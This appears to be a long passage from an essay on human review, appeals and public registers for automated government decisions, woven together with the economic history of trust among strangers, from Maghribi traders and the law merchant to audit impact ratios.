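Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) complain that policymakers rely on human review despite little evidence about what affects it under real conditions. Existing studies suggest that reviewers need enough time, among other things. Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". Giving 20 minutes to each of the 5,850 flags in the worked example would take 1,950 hours, a little more than one official's working year, which seems affordable for an agency with 100,000 claimants. Two minutes each would take only 195 hours, but officials would hardly have time to telephone anyone.

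More time won't help an official who has no other information to check. If Dana's official sees only the mark and two earnings totals, she can't discover that the program is wrong, because she has the same information it had. She needs the payslips, or at least the dates of the payments. Angelova and colleagues mention similar evidence from radiology, where AI predictions didn't make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information. Dana's official has an easier task than a bail judge in one respect, because she can find out what happened to the wages, while the judge has to predict what a defendant will do.

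The official must also have the authority to clear the mark and know when to do so. Participants in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Dana's agency could tell officials to clear a mark, without asking a supervisor, whenever the payslips explain the gap.

Authority to depart from a program's recommendation is of little use if officials are afraid to exercise it. In the bail study, pretrial officers could do so with a supervisor's approval. They did in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. They may have had good reasons in individual cases, but fear of blame would produce the same pattern. If a released defendant commits a crime, people look for someone to blame, but no one can prove that a detained defendant would have behaved well.

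A recommendation can shift this blame. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent, perhaps because judges would be blamed less if something went wrong. At Dana's agency, the mark protects an official from blame if she stops an honest claimant's payment, but exposes her to criticism if she clears someone who has committed fraud. To counter this, managers would have to treat wrongly stopped payments as seriously as missed frauds, and accept that a reasonable decision to clear a marked claimant will sometimes be wrong.

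Green thinks agencies should have to show that human review works before they rely on it, and let the public examine the evidence before they adopt an algorithm. Agencies could gather this evidence by testing officials with invented claims, like those an inspector might submit. Some of the claims would have to be correctly flagged, because an official who cleared every claim would catch all the wrongly flagged ones without reviewing any.

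### What a person needs to contest a decision

Dana knows things that the official may not, such as how often her employer pays late. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. Institutions control jobs, loans and benefits that people need to carry out their plans. Someone who doesn't know how an institution makes its decisions can't plan around its rules or object when it treats her wrongly, and an explanation helps her do both.

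One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs by employers that screened applicants with a personality test. According to a lawsuit, the test was irrelevant to the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. The case depended on showing that employers had rejected Behm because of his test results.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation gives people a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. For them, it is enough if the information shows a serious possibility of error, so that somebody ought to review the case, even if it doesn't prove that the decision was wrong.

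An explanation that helps someone succeed next time is often useless for contesting the decision. If the lender tells Lena that an income of €40,000 would have been enough, she learns what to aim for but has no reason to think the refusal was wrong. To contest it, she would need to know whether the result depended on something the lender shouldn't have considered, such as her race. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to rely on a counterfactual that shows this, even if a smaller change to something else would also have reversed the decision.

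A lender has little reason to volunteer evidence that its program discriminates, and a thorough check requires many counterfactuals. A program might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. With $k$ suspect characteristics, there are $2^k-1$ combinations to test, counting single characteristics, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

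A decision can also be wrong without any discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a generally accurate hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun. The model wouldn't have predicted this if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets can be low in iron, so his diet is a sensible factor to consider. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He has a good argument that the pattern doesn't apply to him, but he needs to know enough medicine to make it.

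Counterfactuals can also fail to reveal mistakes in the data, such as a missed payment that belongs to another customer. Showing people their records and asking them to point out any errors is much simpler. Dana needs to see the two earnings figures and the payment dates more than she needs a sophisticated explanation.

Where the data are correct, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a better test score. The number of questions would have to be limited, because enough of them might let someone reconstruct the model or uncover private information. Critics of the right to explanation think such help costs too much and would prefer independent institutions to establish that models are safe. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves individuals with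 no part in defending themselves, but they don't settle how much expense is reasonable.

Their analysis assumes that no human took part in the decision. With an official involved, Dana would also have to find out whether the official relied on a bad mark or had separate grounds for stopping the payment.

### Why most errors survive appeals

Good explanations and fair tribunals correct few mistakes if hardly anyone appeals. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, 10 per cent of the people affected appeal, and 60 per cent of those appeals succeed. The number of errors left is

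$$1000\times(1-0.10\times0.60)=940$$

Even if the tribunal decided all of these appeals correctly, 900 errors would remain. If the share of people who appeal doubled and the success rate stayed the same, 880 would remain. To correct half the errors at that success rate, 83 per cent of the people affected would have to appeal.

These rates are invented, but they show how easily an agency could misread its own record. If the 1,000 errors were among 10,000 decisions, the agency could report that tribunals had overturned only 0.6 per cent of its decisions, although 10 per cent were wrong. Critics could overestimate the error rate if they took a tribunal upholding 60 per cent of appeals to mean that 60 per cent of all decisions were wrong, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Having the tribunal examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions would give a better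 estimate.

People have many reasons not to appeal that are unrelated to whether the decision was right. Some don't realise that it was wrong, or that a program was involved. Others are ill, struggle with official letters or miss the deadline. Some may fear that an appeal will make the agency look harder at the rest of their claim. Losing the money can also make appealing harder. For example, Dana may have to take extra shifts to pay her rent when she should be collecting payslips.

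Letting a small error go can also be sensible. Someone who wrongly loses €50 may not want to spend two days recovering it, but if 10,000 people make that choice, the agency keeps €500,000 that belongs to them. An agency that learns about its mistakes only from appeals therefore mostly hears about large errors affecting confident, well-advised people.

### From one appeal to everyone affected

The calculation above assumes that each successful appeal corrects one decision. Defenders of appeals can reply that an appeal may expose a fault in the whole system, especially when a program applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose late wages caused 500 of the 1,000 errors. At the rates above, appeals correct 30 of these and leave 470. If the agency then searches its records and finds and corrects 80 per cent of those 470, it fixes another 376. The total left falls from 940 errors to 564.

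Tribunal rulings on Robodebt did not lead to a correction of the scheme itself. They were unpublished, and each was binding only in its own case. Abiri argues that people need an impartial second look at decisions, with published timelines and remedies that correct the rules as well as the individual outcomes.

A first step would be to publish the results of appeals, without names but with the cause of each error. The results should include cases that the agency concedes before a hearing, since otherwise the agency could hide a fault by conceding to everyone who complains. A welfare adviser who had read about three claimants with late wages would then recognise the same problem in Dana's case.

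The agency should also have to apply a ruling to other people whose cases are the same in the relevant respects. This could spread a bad ruling, since junior tribunals work quickly and make mistakes. To guard against this, the agency could take the question to a higher court, as long as it stopped using the disputed method in the meantime.

Neither measure helps people who never learn about the ruling, so the agency should have a duty to look for them. This may be fairly easy with a program that follows fixed rules. Dana's agency could search for every claim in which two months' wages arrived on the same day, recalculate the income and pay any money owed without waiting for the claimant to ask. It is harder with a neural network, because officials may not know exactly which other cases share the fault. The agency could run old cases through a corrected model and have officials re-examine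 those where the result changed.

The search can start before anyone appeals. If officials write down why they clear each mark, and late wages come up 20 times in the same month, the agency has enough reason to start looking.

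## How did people come to rely on strangers and on impersonal rules?

Dana will probably never meet the people who decide her appeal, and she can't check for herself whether they are fair. People have long relied on strangers in this way. Economic historians have paid particular attention to medieval merchants, who often handed over goods months before they learned whether the other side had kept its word.

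### When honesty pays

Suppose two traders exchange goods once a month. If both are honest, each gains 3. If one sends worthless goods and receives good ones, he gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single exchange, a trader does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat.

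If they expect to go on trading, each can threaten to cheat for ever once the other has cheated. A cheat then gains an extra 2 this month and loses 2 in every later month. Let $\delta$ be the value of a gain next month as a share of the same gain today. Honesty pays if the later losses are worth at least as much as the extra gain:

$$2\delta+2\delta^2+2\delta^3+\dots=\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}\ge 2$$

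This is true whenever $\delta$ is at least one half. *Trust and Arena Size* (Elsner and Schwardt, 2012) gives the general formula for this threshold, which is the extra gain from cheating (5 − 3) divided by the gap between the payoffs from cheating an honest partner and from mutual cheating (5 − 1). The value of $\delta$ depends on how patient the traders are and how likely they are to meet again. A trader who sees a 60 per cent chance that he won't deal with his partner again can't value next month's gains at more than 0.4 of today's, so he will cheat.

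A travelling merchant might never meet the same partner twice. If he cheats one, that partner can't punish him, but later partners can if they hear what he did. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9 and there is a chance $p$ that word gets out, after which everyone cheats him. Losing 2 a month from next month onwards is equivalent to losing $2\times0.9/0.1=18$ today. Cheating gains him 2 now but loses him $18p$ on average, so gossip can keep him honest even if $p$ is as low as one ninth.

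This result depends on strong assumptions. Traders must not know which deal will be their last. If they did, they would cheat in that deal, which would remove the reason to be honest in the one before it, and so on back to the first. The gossip must be true, and those who hear it must act on it. A cheat must be unable to start again in another port under another name. The temptation must stay small. If cheating on one rich cargo gained a trader an extra 20 instead of 2, he would cheat even if he were certain that everyone would find out, because his reputation is worth only 18.

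*Trust among Strangers* describes a simulation in which a norm of trusting others and repaying their trust becomes stable even though people differ in how often and how harshly they punish.

Even when all the conditions hold, traders may never start being honest, because if everyone expects to be cheated, a trader gains nothing by being the only honest one. Elsner and Schwardt ask how many honest traders are needed. Suppose traders are paired at random and keep the same partner. Some are honest until their partner cheats, and the rest always cheat. With the payoffs above and a $\delta$ of 0.9, the honest traders do better on average than the cheats if they make up more than one in 17 of the population. If $\delta$ is 0.6, they must make up more than half. Elsner and Schwardt also find that a smaller share is enough in a small population, where the same two people are more likely to meet again.

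A trader who is honest for these reasons fits Hardin's theory of trust, because he has an interest in keeping the relationship going. But he can't easily build such a relationship with everybody in a large market, and news of his conduct may not travel far enough to make up for that.

### The Maghribi traders and their agents

The Maghribis were Jewish traders of North African origin who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sold goods through agents in distant ports, who could easily run off with a cargo or lie about what it sold for. The economist Avner Greif thinks the Maghribis solved this problem by writing letters. Many of their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers that might mention God.

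In Greif's account, restated in *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012), an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing the business of the others in the group, which Greif calls a coalition. He explains why a merchant in Sicily would turn away a capable agent for cheating somebody in Egypt, without assuming loyalty or indignation. An agent with a bad name expects little future work, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and a sensible merchant will prefer someone else. This reasoning holds only if merchants expect one another to shun cheats. If they expect only the victim to react, a known cheat has as much to lose as anyone and is no riskier to hire.

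In the letters, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money, complained that nobody had ever suffered such rejection and that he could find no one to trade with. Another trader, Khallūf ben Mūsā, sold a merchant's pepper cheaply and later got a better price for his own. He shared the difference with the merchant, although he had no legal duty to and planned to deal with him less in future. Greif infers that Khallūf was protecting his reputation among other merchants.

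The economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some Maghribi traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally. But they say the Maghribis also went to court to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did. Greif's web page *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* quotes them as saying that the evidence allows "no sensible conclusions" about how important the law was compared with other ways of enforcing agreements.

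Greif answers that he never denied the Maghribis used courts. He disputes whether a court could keep an agent honest once the agent had the goods. He says the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in a Muslim court. Some of the argument is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie took one letter to mean that Abūn's accusers had spoken in a court of law, but Greif points out that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered.

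He also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who he thinks relied more on courts. Among the Maghribis, 71 per cent of regular traders worked both as merchants and as other people's agents, compared with 21 per cent in twelfth-century Genoa. This fits his theory, since an agent with his own business has more to lose if other traders turn against him. About 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' behaviour, while thousands of letters in one Genoese archive never reveal the details of a deal to outsiders. These comparisons suggest that the two groups worked differently, but the Genoese letters date from the sixteenth century, so the 500 years between the two sets of letters could explain some of the contrast.

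One case seems to support both sides. Around 1040, Ya‘qūb ibn ‘Allān of Fustat complained in court that his agent in Tunisia, Yaḥyā, had kept the money from a sale. After several unsuccessful appeals, he threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā wrote that people had become hostile and that those who owed him money were refusing to pay. Greif concludes that the court was weak and reputation was strong. Yet Ya‘qūb kept returning to the court, and the hostility began when a power of attorney reached Tunisia. Greif himself says that courts helped by making cheating public. It is therefore hard to say what either reputation or the courts would have achieved alone, and the surviving letters may never be enough to settle the question.

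### A judge without police

As trade grew, merchants could no longer keep track of one another by letter. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, work out how little information they would need. In their model, no two traders ever meet twice and nobody can observe anyone else's deals. Without an institution, everybody cheats. Telling everyone everything would solve the problem but would cost far too much. They instead introduce a judge, whom they call the law merchant, who keeps records but has no power to seize goods or imprison anyone. Each deal then has six steps:

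1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier award of damages.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who has been honest and lost out can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays the damages or refuses.
6. The judge records any unpaid award and reports it to later traders who ask.

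Traders deal honestly only if both have made the enquiry and neither has an unpaid award. Otherwise each tries to cheat the other, so in practice they don't do business.

We can see why this works by adding the judge to the earlier example, with $\delta$ still at 0.9. Honest trade brings each side 2 more than mutual cheating. If an enquiry costs 0.5, a trader in good standing gains 1.5 from each future deal, and together those deals are worth $9\times1.5=13.5$ to him today. He will therefore pay damages of up to 13.5 to keep his record clean, even though nobody can force him to.

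The damages must also be large enough. They must cost the cheat at least 2, or cheating would still pay, and they must give the victim a reason to complain. Suppose a complaint costs 3 and half of whatever the cheat pays is lost in moving the money. The cheat must then pay at least 6 for the victim to recover the 3. Writing $J$ for what the cheat pays, the system works if

$$\max\left(2,\ \frac{3}{0.5}\right)\le J\le \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times(2-0.5)$$

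so any $J$ from 6 to 13.5 will do. If the traders lived so far apart that 80 per cent of each payment was lost, the damages would have to be at least 15. The cheat would rather lose his good name than pay that much, so victims wouldn't complain and the system would collapse.

The rule that only people who enquire can complain gives a trader a reason to pay for a check on his partner's record, even when everyone is honest. If he doesn't check, he can't complain, so his partner can cheat him without being punished. By protecting himself, he also helps to punish past cheats. When the system works, nobody cheats, so the traders pay for enquiries but never for complaints or damages.

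This assumes the judge is honest. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can sometimes resist a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid award unless they bribe him. If they expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay again, they will refuse and give up the deal, and the judge will lose his fee. A cheat who bribes the judge to hide a real award is harder to stop, because both gain. Milgrom and colleagues call this the hardest problem and leave it unsolved. They also don't explain how news of a cheat would travel between trading centres.

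The Champagne fairs were the centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. They refused entry to merchants in bad standing, so a merchant could presume, without making enquiries, that anyone he met inside had paid his debts.

Historians have strongly criticised this picture. An article on the website Naked Capitalism (2015) says that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, also find that public institutions enforced contracts there. The legal scholar Emily Kadens goes further and calls the story of a medieval law merchant a myth, arguing that merchants had little need for a specialised law.

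These criticisms weaken the history more than the model. Milgrom and colleagues say that the judge could be a local official and that a lord could appoint him. The model requires only that the judge has no power over merchants once they have gone home. It still explains how a simple public record can keep strangers honest, but the fairs no longer look like evidence that merchants can manage without public authority. Milgrom and colleagues thought that states eventually kept traders honest more cheaply. A state that can seize a cheat's property doesn't need every trader to pay for an enquiry before every deal.

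### Holding a whole town liable

The judge in the model has to know who each trader is. Greif (2006), in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange*, describes an arrangement that required less knowledge of the traders. He calls an exchange impersonal if a merchant's decision to trade doesn't depend on expecting to deal with the same partner again, on knowing how the partner has behaved, or on being able to warn others about him. Greif thinks European towns made such exchange possible by holding their members liable for one another's debts.

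Suppose a merchant from Florence buys wool in London on credit and disappears. The Londoners seize the goods of other Florentines in the city and keep them until Florence makes the debtor pay. The court in Florence has a reason to act even if it doesn't care about the London seller, because other Florentine merchants have lost their goods, and it knows where the debtor's house is. The seller therefore needs to know only that the buyer comes from Florence. Greif's *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* describes how towns used their power over their own members to enforce contracts between members of different towns, with no impartial third party above the towns.

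The arrangement was hard on the other Florentines, who had done nothing wrong. It also worked less well as trade grew. In a big town, merchants knew fewer of their fellow merchants and had less control over them, and a swindler could more easily lie about where he came from. Rich merchants had more goods at risk and less reason to accept liability for the debts of poor ones. Greif dates the move towards individual liability to the late thirteenth century, and thinks collective liability helped cause the growth that made it unworkable. Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that it mattered much at the Champagne fairs, where they find no sign that groups of merchants, rather than public authorities, enforced contracts.

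### Relying on rules and offices

Once each person is responsible for his own debts, a creditor needs a court that treats a stranger's claim like a neighbour's. Such a court would apply what the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), calls abstract rules. These apply to anyone who meets their conditions, including people the lawmaker has never heard of, whereas commands tell particular people what to do. An order to Marco to deliver ten bales to Pietro is a command, while a law that anyone who delivers late must refund a tenth of the price is an abstract rule.

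Hayek saw two advantages in abstract rules. People can plan around them, much as they plan around the laws of nature, because they know in advance what will happen if, for example, they deliver goods late. People also don't depend on the judge's will, because he has to order a refund whether he likes the buyer or not. Two people can therefore do business without sharing a religion or approving of each other's aims, as long as they expect the same rule to apply to both.

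But somebody still has to apply the rule. A buyer who relies on the courts assumes that whoever happens to be the judge will do what the office requires. The sociologist Lynne Zucker studied how Americans came to make assumptions like this in *Production of Trust* (1986). She distinguishes three sources of trust:

| Source | What the trust rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Past dealings, or a reputation for them | A grocer who has always given fair weight |
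| Characteristics | Shared background, such as family or ethnicity | A lender from the same village |
| Institutions | Formal arrangements that don't depend on knowing the person | A licensed doctor or an insured bank deposit |

Zucker argues that the first two sources became less reliable in the United States between 1840 and 1920. Immigrants arrived from many countries, Americans moved often, and businesses often failed, so people less often shared a history or background. Professional qualifications, regulation and financial intermediaries then spread, partly because they gave strangers another reason to trust one another. Her categories overlap in practice. Someone who chooses a licensed doctor on a cousin's recommendation might rely on all three.

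The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann asked why people accept such arrangements without understanding them. He thought that trust makes life simpler, because nobody could act if they first had to consider everything that might go wrong. Someone who accepts a banknote assumes that the monetary system works, and that other people will accept the note because they assume so too. She doesn't assess the character of central bankers. Luhmann called this trust in systems, and thought it sturdier than trust in a person, since one bad experience rarely destroys it. It is also harder to check, because only experts can inspect the system's controls, so most people trust that somebody else is checking.

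Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, turn part of this idea into a strategy for repeated games. A player checks everything a partner does until the partner has a good enough record, then checks only occasionally. In their model, this helps cooperation most when checking is costly and the temptation to cheat is high. Suppose a shopkeeper inspects a supplier's first five deliveries and then, at random, one in five of the rest. Over 50 deliveries, she inspects about 14. But the supplier could behave well for the first five and then start to cheat, in which case he would make five bad deliveries on average, including the one she catches. Occasional checks therefore make sense if she can tolerate that many bad deliveries, which is more likely with vegetables than with medicines.

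Anthony Giddens, a British sociologist, thought Luhmann's account left out the staff. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), he argues that people meet large systems at "access points", where someone represents the system face to face. A nervous passenger can't inspect the engines but can see that the cabin crew look calm. A patient judges medicine partly by how the doctor behaves. According to Giddens, people ultimately trust the system and not its representative, but a good encounter can reassure them and a bad one can make them cynical about the whole system.

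Giddens accurately describes how people feel, but the crew's manner is no better evidence than the crest on Dana's letter, because airlines train crews to look calm whatever state the engines are in.

### Are people who trade with strangers fairer?

The calculations above assume that traders care only about their own gain. Most people care about more than that, and markets may have helped to change how they treat strangers. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues tested this idea in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), using three games in 15 populations around the world, from hunter-gatherers to wage-earners.

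In the first game, one player divides a sum of money, about a day's local wage, with an anonymous person who has no say. In the second, the other person can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the third, an onlooker can give up some of his own money to punish a player who makes a stingy offer. The researchers measured how involved people were in markets by the share of their calories they bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

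People in populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. In the first game, average offers ranged from 26 to 47 per cent of the money. The researchers estimated that a population that bought all its food and followed a world religion (Islam or Christianity) would offer about 23 percentage points more than one that bought none and followed a local religion. The link with religion was weaker than the link with markets and didn't appear in every game. People in larger communities were also more willing to punish low offers. This makes sense if gossip discourages unfair behaviour in a village but not in a city, where the chance $p$ that others hear about it is much lower.

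The study covered only fifteen populations, and a correlation can't prove that markets made people fairer. People who were already fair to strangers may have found it easier to trade with them. The researchers allowed for differences in wealth, income and schooling, but other differences they didn't measure could have affected the results. The anonymous recipients also came from the player's own community, so the games measure how people treat an unidentified neighbour more than how they would treat a foreigner.

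Such games also may not predict everyday behaviour. Michael Gurven, one of Henrich's co-authors, had earlier studied the Tsimane of Bolivia with Jeffrey Winking and found little connection between how generous people were in games and how much they cooperated in village life. An unexpected gift of cash from a visiting researcher is unusual, and people who use money every day may simply have clearer ideas about how to share it.

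Still, people in even the least generous population gave away about a quarter of the money when they could have kept it all. That is hard to explain if people are as selfish as the traders in the models. Institutions may therefore need fewer penalties than the models suggest, at least where people already expect to treat each other fairly.

### Who guards the guardians?

Courts, inspectors and record-keepers can cheat too, so they may need guards of their own. The evolutionary scientist Lie-Panis argues in *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* that this chain of guards doesn't have to be endless, because each guard is easier to watch than the people he guards.

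He gives the example of Japanese villages in the Tokugawa period (1603–1868), which shared forests and limited when each household could cut wood. The forests were too large for neighbours to see who was breaking the rules, so villages hired mounted "detectives", who could demand cash and sake from offenders. A detective might take bribes, but there were few of them and everyone knew their duties, so watching them was much easier than watching every household.

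Lie-Panis and his colleagues built a mathematical model in which people can contribute to an institution that watches for cheating and punishes it. The institution works only if contributing is easy and visible enough for reputation alone to motivate people, and if it can turn their small contributions into penalties strong enough to stop cheating.

The payoffs from the start of this history show how the conditions fit together. A ruined reputation costs a trader 18, so if there is only a 1 in 20 chance that word of cheating gets out, the expected loss is $18/20=0.9$, which is too little to deter someone who gains 2. Suppose each trader pays 0.3 a month for inspectors, who raise the chance to 1 in 5. The fee makes honest trade worth slightly less, so a ruined reputation now costs 15.3, but the expected loss from cheating rises to about 3.1, which is more than the gain. A trader could try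 to save the 0.3 by not contributing, but even if others noticed this only 1 time in 20, he would lose about 0.77 on average, so gossip too weak to prevent cheating is still enough to make traders pay for inspectors.

Modern societies add more layers of oversight. In aviation, supervisors check mechanics, airlines' safety departments check supervisors, national authorities check airlines, and elected politicians answer for the authorities. At each higher level there are fewer people to watch, and their failures are easier to see.

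This is a good answer to the claim that the chain must be endless, but it understates two difficulties. First, having fewer guards also makes each one more worth bribing. An inspector who oversees 100 traders and could charge each of them 1 for his silence stands to gain 100, so he must have much more to lose than any trader does. Good pay and a public role help, but the second difficulty is that the villagers still have to find out about the bribes, and the traders who pay them won't tell. Milgrom and colleagues couldn't solve this problem for a judge who conceals a debt.

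The other difficulty is at the end of the chain, where the public watches the politicians. The public is millions of people, each with little to gain from studying aviation safety and no reputation to lose by ignoring it. In practice they depend on journalists, opposition parties and campaigners to do most of the watching, and they need some reason to trust those groups too. Even then, slow decline in an obscure department may not get the attention that a crash does.

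Lie-Panis accepts that institutions can only amplify cooperation that already exists. In his model, people must be patient enough to value their future reputation, and he thinks material security and social ties make this easier. He cites Robert Putnam's research on Italy, which created regional governments with the same formal rules and powers in 1970. Over two decades, Putnam and his colleagues rated these governments on 12 measures, including how promptly they passed budgets and answered citizens. Northern regions such as Emilia-Romagna did well, while southern ones such as Calabria did badly. If Lie-Panis is right, copying a successful region's rules won't be enough to make government work well in a place where people are poor and have good reason to expect officials to cheat them.

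### Who was left out

The arrangements that made members of a group trustworthy to each other often put outsiders at a disadvantage. Greif's theory predicts this for the Maghribis, even if no one was prejudiced. An outsider couldn't expect work from the other members, so he had less to lose by cheating and was a riskier agent, however honest he was. Greif counts between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 known Maghribi partners and agents, although people of different faiths cooperated a great deal in that society. The Maghribis thought that trade with Christian countries was the most profitable, yet they didn't appoint Italian Jewish traders as agents, and both sides lost money as a result.

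In other cases, the exclusion was deliberate. Milgrom and colleagues describe merchant guilds as protecting local traders from foreigners who might cheat them and disappear. Ogilvie, in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011), argues instead that guilds paid rulers for monopolies and used them to keep out competitors, including women, Jews and migrants, which raised prices for customers. A guild could do both, because buyers could use its membership list to decide whom to trust, and the guild could use the same list to decide whom to stop from trading.

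Formal qualifications, which Zucker counts among the institutional sources of trust, can have a similar effect. In 1910 the educator Abraham Flexner published a report that called for much higher standards in American medical schools. Many of the schools that closed afterwards had been dreadful, so patients had more reason to trust that a licensed doctor was competent. But five of the seven medical schools for black students also closed, and because most other schools wouldn't admit black students, many lost their chance of getting a licence.

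Abstract rules ought to do better, because they don't mention particular people. Hayek admitted that even a general rule could severely restrict freedom, but thought this unlikely as long as the rule also bound those who made and enforced it. The historian Ronald Hamowy objected in 1961 that this isn't much protection. A ban on a religious practice applies to everyone, but takes no freedom from a lawmaker who doesn't follow that religion. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit also applied to everyone, but it ruined parents who made small mistakes and posed no risk to ministers who didn't claim the benefit.

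Lawmakers can also choose conditions that pick out a group without naming it. In 1910 Oklahoma required voters to pass a literacy test, but exempted anyone whose ancestors had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866. Almost no black Americans could vote at that date, so in practice the exemption was for white people. The Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1915. Hayek's test for a rule that treats groups differently was whether people both inside and outside the group accept the distinction as justified. Oklahoma's rule would clearly have failed. But applying the test requires someone to ask the people whom a rule burdens, and Oklahoma's rule was designed to take away their vote.

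## Who can check automated decisions on the public's behalf?

Dana can't inspect the program that marked her claim, just as she can't inspect an aircraft's engines or a bank's accounts. Aircraft and banks have inspectors, and others oversee those inspectors. Automated decisions have fewer such checkers, and many of them are new.

Three tests help in judging possible checkers. First, a checker must be able to see what matters, which in Dana's case includes how the program produces a mark and what officials do with it. Second, it must gain more by telling the truth than by hiding it. Third, when it finds a fault, it or somebody else must be able to make the agency change. In Robodebt, the Ombudsman fell short on the first test because an official misled the investigation, and the tribunal fell short on the third because it could cancel only one debt at a time.

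### Public registers

People can't check a program they don't know exists, so some governments publish lists of the systems they use. Canada released its first government-wide register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 86 per cent of the entries described systems meant for government staff. Such systems can still affect the public, as in Dana's case, where an official saw the mark on the claim.

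A typical entry covers what the system does, who built it and what data it uses, although about a quarter of entries don't specify the data. Das and colleagues found much less about how staff learn to use the systems, how uncertain the results are, or when staff may disagree with them. For example, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but a traveller can't learn from its entry whether an officer must act on a flag. Chinook, a tool used to process visa applications, isn't listed under that name, despite widespread concern about it.

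The researchers studied the entries, not the systems, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it, but an outsider can't tell which ones do.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined whether an ordinary person could find out from an agency's website that it automates decisions. It looked at 23 agencies that had legal authority to do so. According to its January 2026 report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, four agencies disclosed that they used automated decision-making, nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on it.

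Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the authority to automate decisions doesn't necessarily use it. The OAIC judged from outside evidence that two more were probably using automation, though its agency-by-agency results seem to show three. One agency stated on its website that it didn't use AI in decisions without human oversight, but it had an automated system that calculated fees. The statement could be true, because a fee calculator needn't involve AI, but the same wording could have concealed Robodebt. The Commissioner therefore wants agencies to list every type of automation they use, including simple calculators. According to the OAIC's *ICON alert edition 30*, the Commissioner has since updated the official guidelines to put the recommendations into effect.

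California lets agencies decide for themselves what to list in its inventory of high-risk automated systems. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state's employment department said it used none, although in late 2020 it had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after a contractor's software gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed about 600,000 of those claims as legitimate. The prisons department also reported none, although it scores most inmates on their risk of reoffending. Six bodies didn't reply for the next inventory. The California Department of Technology's *AB 302 High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) sets out a plan to contact their executives.

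A register therefore depends on agencies having reasons to fill it in honestly, and an agency with an embarrassing program has a reason not to. One possible remedy is in Australia's Freedom of Information Act, which protects a person from harm caused by a rule that an agency failed to publish, if she could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about the rule. For example, a claimant who had known about income averaging might have kept her payslips. If agencies risked losing cases on this ground, they would have a better reason to publish.

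### What an auditor measures

An independent audit can go further than a register, because the auditor examines results. The most common measurement in hiring compares how often different groups succeed. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is the impact ratio:

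$$\frac{40/100}{50/100}=0.8$$

American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rough guide, so the ratio alone doesn't establish whether an employer broke the law.

The ratio can look acceptable even when a tool is biased. For tools that score people instead of choosing them, New York City's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for getting an interview is 0.25.

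Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 60 were women and only ten of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the tools they studied could fall below four-fifths once they allowed for applicants with missing data.

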